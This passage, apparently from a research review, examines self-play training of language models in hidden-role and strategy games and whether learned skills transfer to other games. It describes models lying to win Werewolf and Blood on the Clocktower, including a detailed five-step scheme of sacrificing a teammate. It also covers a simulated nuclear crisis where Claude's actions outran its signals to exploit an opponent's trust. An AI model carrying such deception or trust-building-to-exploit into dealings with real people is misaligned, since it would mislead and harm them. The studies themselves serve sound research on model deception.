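They then trained every player on one side together, rewarding role inference, influence and useful events such as voting out an opponent, but not winning itself. In nine-player Werewolf, the good side's win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. The trained team also played 100 games against werewolves run by each of nine other models, and won between 72% and 96% of the games against each model.

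These are large gains, but the good players were all copies of one model, and they are the majority, so they can outvote the werewolves whenever they agree on a target. Like Sarkar's silent crewmates, Zhang's villagers may have a private convention, such as trusting players who sound like themselves. Testing them against unfamiliar werewolves cannot rule this out, because those werewolves would sound different and the convention would still expose them. A better test would seat the trained model with villagers run by other models or by people. The werewolves also never trained to beat this team, unlike the adversary that trained to beat KataGo.

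Blind reviewers gave the trained team's games 2.52 out of 5 overall and the untrained model's 1.43. The score for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, which could be chance, and the trained players still repeated accusations and changed their suspicions abruptly. Zhang and colleagues describe the reviewers as invited people, but one of their checks excludes games in which the opponent, Qwen3.7-Plus, overlapped with a "scalable evaluator", which suggests that a language model gave some of the ratings.

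### A conspiracy in Blood on the Clocktower

Larger models can already carry out elaborate deceptions. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel spent about $20,000 on matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a game similar to Werewolf in which almost every player has a special power. The evil players know each other, and their leader, the Demon, kills someone each night. The good players try to execute the Demon by vote before too few of them are left.

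Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ranks the models from 386 games in which copies of one model formed the good team and copies of another formed the evil team. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first. It was about 430 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on the Elo scale used in chess. By the Elo formula, the stronger side should win

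1 / (1 + 10^(−430/400)) ≈ 92%

of games between the two.

In one game, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The scheme had five steps:

1. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives information about who might be evil.
2. An evil teammate, the Baron, whose power did not depend on staying alive, privately suggested that the Demon accuse him. "I'm expendable," he wrote.
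3. The Demon accused the Baron, and the good players executed him.
4. The Undertaker, a good player who can learn an executed player's role, announced that the dead player had indeed been the Baron.
5. The good players concluded that the Demon's information was real. The Demon became the most trusted player at the table, went on killing at night and won.

The scheme was strong because the decisive evidence came from an honest player, the Undertaker, whose statements were all true. The good players' only mistake was to assume that an evil player would not betray a teammate.

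Patel also sees limits in how well current models strategise and reason over long horizons. The games are limited as evidence too. Copies of the same model may agree on a plan more easily than strangers would, and no people took part. Patel picked the schemes because they were impressive, so they do not show how often the models manage anything similar.

A model can rank high without being a better liar. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a summary of Patel's results, reports that OpenAI's advantage lies mainly on the good side, where its models are more sceptical of isolated evidence. The two companies' models are nearly equal as liars. A model's skill on the two sides can also differ widely. On Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 88% of its games as good and 58% as evil, though it played only 26 matches.

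In an earlier Werewolf test called WOLF, players were worse at detecting lies than at telling them. According to *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), the werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns, while other players judged honesty with only about 52% accuracy. The test relied on the speakers' own reports of whether they had lied, so the true figures may differ.

### Where the schemes come from

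The Baron's death resembles AlphaZero's sacrifices, since the evil team gave up something early for an advantage that lasted the whole game. But human players of Mafia, which Werewolf is based on, also know this trick well. They call it "bussing", as in throwing a teammate under the bus, and strategy guides discuss it at length. The training data of any model trained on a large part of the internet probably includes descriptions of it.

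Different models have also found the same trick in different games. The Decoder describes a Werewolf benchmark by the company Foaster.ai in which a werewolf sacrificed its teammate to look more trustworthy, and stresses that nobody had programmed the move. Even without explicit scripting, the most likely source is human text, although undisclosed self-play on such games is also possible.

To settle the question, researchers would need to count how often a model betrays a teammate before and after self-play on the game, and how often experienced human players do. Where researchers have documented the training, it produced simpler traits than the Baron scheme. Xu's werewolves spread their victims evenly, and Zhang's Assassin mostly kept quiet.

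Models without such training sometimes equivocate rather than lie outright. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, March 2026) reports on 1,100 games of Among Us between copies of Llama 3.2. Gemini classified 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened", and only 2.2% as outright falsehoods. Neither kind reliably helped the impostors win.

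Milkowski and Weninger think safety training may explain this, since it penalises plain falsehoods more than vagueness. They also found more deception in games with more ejections and read this as a response to suspicion. But they counted statements per game, and games with more ejections usually have more meetings, and therefore more talk of every kind. They also tested only one older family of models, Llama 3.2. Astra's Demon lied outright about its role, so not all language models deceive by being vague.

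### Signals and actions in a simulated crisis

A player can also hide its intentions when everyone knows which side it is on. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) had three language models lead fictional nuclear powers through 21 crises. In each round, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could be quite different. The models remembered earlier rounds, so a false signal could damage the sender's credibility.

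The three models behaved very differently. GPT-5.2 usually did what it said it would and avoided escalation, and its opponents learned that they could safely push it further. When a game had a deadline, however, it suddenly launched large nuclear attacks. In one such game, GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini shortly after Gemini predicted that it would stay passive. Gemini was erratic and often threatening. No model used any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender.

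Claude's signals almost always matched its actions while the stakes were low. Once a conflict escalated, its actions regularly went further than its signals, and its rivals were slow to adjust. Payne interprets this as Claude deliberately building trust to exploit it. But a model that simply reconsidered its interests every round could produce the same pattern, much as Diplodocus could support a neighbour one year and attack the next without a long-term plan.

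Claude's written reasoning gives Payne's interpretation some support. Before one nuclear strike, Claude noted that its opponent probably expected "continued restraint based on my previous responses" and that the attack would exploit this. To show that Claude had kept its word earlier in order to exploit the opponent's trust later, one would need to find that plan in its reasoning from the peaceful rounds.

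## Whether skill learned in one game carries to others

Zhang's villagers and Liao's bargainers were tested in the games they had trained on. Transfer in the most literal sense requires an agent to play a new game better because of the weights it acquired in an old one.

AlphaZero's training method worked for Go, chess and shogi because it requires little beyond the legal moves, the position that follows each move and the final result. But a network trained on one of these games could not play another, even though all three are board games. A Go network has 362 outputs, one for each point on the board and one for passing, so it has no output for a bishop taking a knight. Relabelling the outputs would not help much, because the weights encode patterns such as surrounded stones, which do not occur in chess.

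A language model can attempt any of these games in text, but even a good move loses if the model writes it in the wrong format. A better score in a new game may therefore reflect better strategy or just fewer rejected moves.

### Self-play on three small games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and Simple Negotiation, a zero-sum trading game. The same model played both sides. On each turn it wrote out its reasoning and then a move, and it received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

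The two sides of a game may not have equal chances, so Liu and colleagues kept a separate baseline for each role in each game. The baseline b is a running average of that role's results. If a game ends with result R, training makes the words that the player wrote more or less probable in proportion to

A = R − b

If the first player at noughts and crosses wins 70% of games and loses the rest, the baseline, or average score with a win as 1 and a loss as −1, is 0.4 for the first player and −0.4 for the second. Subtracting the baseline makes a win count for 0.6 when the model moves first and 1.4 when it moves second, the harder position. Without these baselines, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only its moves, and its score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12%.

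With the baselines, self-play on poker, noughts and crosses, and negotiation raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5%. Three training runs gave almost the same result. A copy trained instead to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model reached 39.7%, and doubling the number of winning games did not help. Self-play on poker alone raised the average to 43.4%, compared with 41.3% for noughts and crosses alone and 40.0% for negotiation alone.

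To explain the gains, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for recurring patterns in the model's reasoning. Late in training, the model worked through cases one at a time in 72% of the poker games examined and 71% of the mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the poker games but only 28% of the solutions. The similar rates for working through cases are weak evidence that the habit came from poker, since mathematicians often do this too and the model had learned from plenty of mathematical writing.

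### What happened in unseen games

Liu and colleagues also tested the trained models on games they had not practised. In Snake, players steer around a grid, collecting apples and avoiding collisions. In Pig Dice, a player may keep rolling to add points but loses the turn's points by rolling a 1. Truth and Deception is the closest to the games of language in this report. One player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions and then chooses a statement.

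| Version of the model | Snake | Pig Dice | Truth and Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.8% | 0.2% | 49.6% |
| Instruction-trained, no self-play on these games | 25.2% | 97.6% | 75.5% |
| Self-play on noughts and crosses | 28.1% | 97.6% | 79.9% |
| Self-play on poker | 27.7% | 98.8% | 81.6% |
| Self-play on negotiation | 26.4% | 98.6% | 82.8% |
| Self-play on all three | 31.6% | 99.8% | 84.0% |

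The figures are win rates against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The large gains, even in a game of deception, are weaker evidence of transfer than they first appear. Training on noughts and crosses, which involves no talk, improved results in Truth and Deception nearly as much as training on negotiation did. Ordinary instruction training, which teaches a model to do what a prompt asks, produces most of the same gain. After self-play on all three games, the model's win rate is 8.5 points higher than the instruction-trained model's in Truth and Deception and 6.4 points higher in Snake.

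Liu and colleagues argue that noughts and crosses develops spatial reasoning, poker develops reasoning about probability, and negotiation develops strategic optimisation. Their best evidence comes from matches among three specialist agents, each trained on one of these games. The noughts-and-crosses specialist won 56.0% of its Snake games, the poker specialist won 91.7% of its Pig Dice games, and the negotiation specialist won 55.8% of its Truth and Deception games. Against Gemini, however, the specialists' win rates differed by at most three percentage points in any of these games. The negotiation specialist won only 1.1% of its Pig Dice games against the other specialists but 98.6% against Gemini, which is hard to explain by whether it has a general grasp of probability.

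Transfer is easier to see in a larger version of the same game. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of resources in Simple Negotiation from five to eight, the self-trained model's win rate against Gemini fell only from 33.2% to 31.0%, while that of the model trained to imitate winning games fell from 26.7% to 8.7%. This is good evidence that self-play taught a more flexible skill than imitation did, though only in a zero-sum game.

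*Stratagem* trained a model on the same three games but also used GPT-4 to reward reasoning for being abstract and for developing from turn to turn. The model had an 80% win rate at Truth and Deception, compared with 72% for a model trained by SPIRAL's method. With ten matches per game, that difference is less than one win.

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds a cooperative game, Hanabi. It trained Qwen3-4B on noughts and crosses, three-card poker and a small version of Hanabi, then tested it on Connect Four, a larger poker game and a larger Hanabi, each a harder relative of a training game. A model trained on all three training games improved by 28.7% at the larger poker game and 22.9% at the larger Hanabi. The Hanabi score comes from games between copies of the model, so it may partly reflect private conventions that would fail with other partners.

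Yuan and colleagues also compared self-play with training against a fixed expert opponent. On their scale, the noughts-and-crosses model trained against the expert scored 88.0 at that game when moving first, compared with 75.3 for the self-play model, but it scored lower at Connect Four, with 20.4 compared with 30.7. The poker model trained against a fixed opponent scored zero at every game except the poker it had practised. Those zeros look more like a breakdown in the model's output than a lack of strategy, so the noughts-and-crosses comparison is better evidence that varied opponents help skill carry over.

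Transfer between games does not require self-play. *GlyphBench* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which reinforcement learning on Sokoban or Tetris, puzzle games that need no opponent, improved a model at other games and at tasks in a simulated online shop.

### Format, length and ability the model already had

The simplest alternative explanation is that training taught the models to answer in the required form. SPIRAL's records support this for the early gains. Games averaged 1.69 moves before training and 9.55 by the end. Nobody can win noughts and crosses in fewer than five moves, so many early games probably ended with an invalid move. The base model's 0.2% at Pig Dice also suggests that it broke the rules or never stopped rolling.

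But the answer format alone does not explain the reasoning scores. Liu and colleagues trained the same model, using the same answer format, to play poker against fixed opponents. Its average on the reasoning tests was 33.4% after training against a Gemini model and 29.6% after training against a Mistral model, both below the untrained model's 34.0%. This control is flawed because the model won none of its early games against Gemini and so had few successes to learn from, while in self-play one side wins every game that isn't drawn.

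Longer reasoning is a less likely cause of the gains. In SPIRAL's games, the model's reasoning shrank from about 4,060 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn to about 2,030. Yuan and colleagues used a reward that favored short answers and still found gains. Longer answers on the mathematics tests could still explain the gains, and ruling this out would require a comparison with a fixed limit on length.

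It is harder to rule out that self-play mostly brings out ability the base model already had. Training the same base model directly on 12,000 mathematics problems raised its average to 46.0%, only slightly above the 44.5% from games. If the two kinds of training taught different things, their gains of 12.0 and 10.5 points should largely add up. But games followed by mathematics gave only 46.5%, and mathematics followed by games gave 47.9%. This overlap suggests that both drew on the same ability, though the small model may also have been near its limit.

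The size of the gain also depended on the starting model. Self-play added 10.1 points to Qwen3-8B-Base but only 2.0 to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 to a model that had already learned to reason from a stronger one. Octothinker, a base model from the Llama family, gained 8.0 points, so the effect is not limited to Qwen. Even uninformative rewards might strengthen useful habits in a base model, so Liu and colleagues also tried training against an opponent that moved at random, but that training collapsed. A more direct control would give the model before self-play a hundred attempts at each problem. If it often found the answer at least once, self-play may have made it more reliable without teaching it a new skill.

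A result from a single test can be unreliable. When *Stratagem* reran SPIRAL's method, the trained model scored 45% on one mathematics competition, compared with 50% for the base model and the 61.6% that Liu and colleagues had reported for their own trained model. The competition has 40 questions, so the five-point difference between the base model and the rerun amounts to two questions.

### What the best controls leave for self-play

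The most useful controls come from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*. They had a language model write 26 new zero-sum games modeled on SPIRAL's three, then checked the rules by having a second model program each game independently. A large model, Qwen3-32B, played these games against itself. Smaller models first learned to imitate its reasoning and moves, then trained by playing against themselves.

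Li and colleagues trained other copies of the small models with the same teacher but on different material. This table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 13 reasoning tests.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| The teacher's moves in the new games, without its reasoning | 28.8% |
| The teacher's reasoning on problems that are not games | 60.8% |
| The teacher's reasoning in SPIRAL's three games | 60.6% |
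| The teacher's reasoning in the larger set of games | 62.5% |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9% |

The second row shows that learning to put an answer in the right place is not enough, but it is an imperfect test of format because those examples also taught the model to answer without thinking. In the more important third row, reasoning about logic puzzles and mathematics helped about as much as reasoning about games, so most of the gain came from a good teacher, whatever the subject. For one of the four models, Mistral-Nemo, the non-game problems worked better by 5.8 points.

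Self-play after imitation added between 0.3 and 2.8 points, depending on the model. Two of the four models got slightly worse when self-play used SPIRAL's role baselines instead of baselines estimated by a new method. The self-play scores also appear to come from the best point in each run, which would make such small gains look larger than they are. Training on a wider variety of games helped more clearly. With the amount of training data fixed, the score after imitation rose from 59.1% with four families of games to 63.5% with 23. *GIFT* (2026) likewise criticises earlier research for covering too few kinds of game.

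These results concern skill, mostly at solving problems. A model could become better at Truth and Deception after playing poker without bluffing more often.

### How to test whether style transfers

A direct test could compare how often an agent makes early sacrifices in chess and in negotiation, with sacrifice defined before researchers see any games. In chess, it could mean giving up a piece without winning back equal material within ten moves. In a car sale, it could mean that the seller offers something in the first two turns without asking for anything in return. The definitions should not depend on whether the move succeeds, or the test will confuse style with strength.

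Researchers could make several versions of one language model. Some would train by self-play at chess, some by imitating an equal amount of chess, and some by playing fixed opponents, while others would get no chess training. Each kind of training would need several runs. All the models would then sell cars under the same instructions, with no practice at selling. If the models that sacrifice the most material at chess also concede the most in car sales, that would support treating the two habits as one trait.

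The buyers should include people and models from other companies, assigned at random. Judges should read the transcripts without knowing how each seller was trained, and should compare sales that ended at similar prices, because a good price can lead them to see any move as bold. Suppose untrained sellers offer something free in 20% of sales and self-trained ones in 30%. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 290 sales per group, and more if separate runs differ a lot.

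Existing studies have used parts of this design. *Stratagem* comes closest to a matched comparison of traits. Five human experts scored written reasoning from 50 games on a scale of 1 to 5. The model trained by SPIRAL's method scored 3.24 for abstraction, and the base model scored 2.48. SPIRAL rewards only results, so the more abstract reasoning was a by-product of its training. But the experts scored how the model explains its moves, which may differ from how it plays.

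Yuan and colleagues tested how their game-trained model deals with copies of itself by having the copies debate the answers to test questions. They sorted the failures using an existing list of types. Failures such as ignoring the other debater or straying from the task fell by 11.5%, although none of the training games involved free conversation. The researchers attribute the drop to skills learned in the games. The evidence for a specifically cooperative skill is weaker, because the Hanabi and poker specialists had identical average scores in a second system built for cooperation.

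Social traits outside the reward also changed in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues. Besides Werewolf, they used self-play to train a model in role-played conversations where the two sides, such as a buyer and a seller, often want opposite things. GPT-5 then compared it with the base model in 100 conversations. The trained model sought compromise more, showed more empathy and used promises more, such as when one character proposed fried chicken tonight in return for a salad tomorrow. This is some evidence that self-play does not always produce hard bargainers. But the reward included a score for the relationship between the characters, GPT-5 had also given the training rewards, and the test used the same kind of conversation as the training.

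The buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* kept its advantage against unfamiliar sellers, including hostile ones and ones stronger than those it had trained with. Liao's self-trained bargainers bargained with people, and the experts who reviewed Diplodocus did not know which agent they were judging. However, all three studies tested agents only in the game they had trained on.

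*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a shared setting for the full test, a competition in which 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games with a common interface and complete records of play. The games include Secret Mafia, a hidden-role game, and the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Researchers could use the records to check whether agents that betray early in one of these games also do so in the other. To trace such a habit to self-play, they would have to enter versions of one model that differ only in self-play training, because agents from different teams can differ in many other ways.
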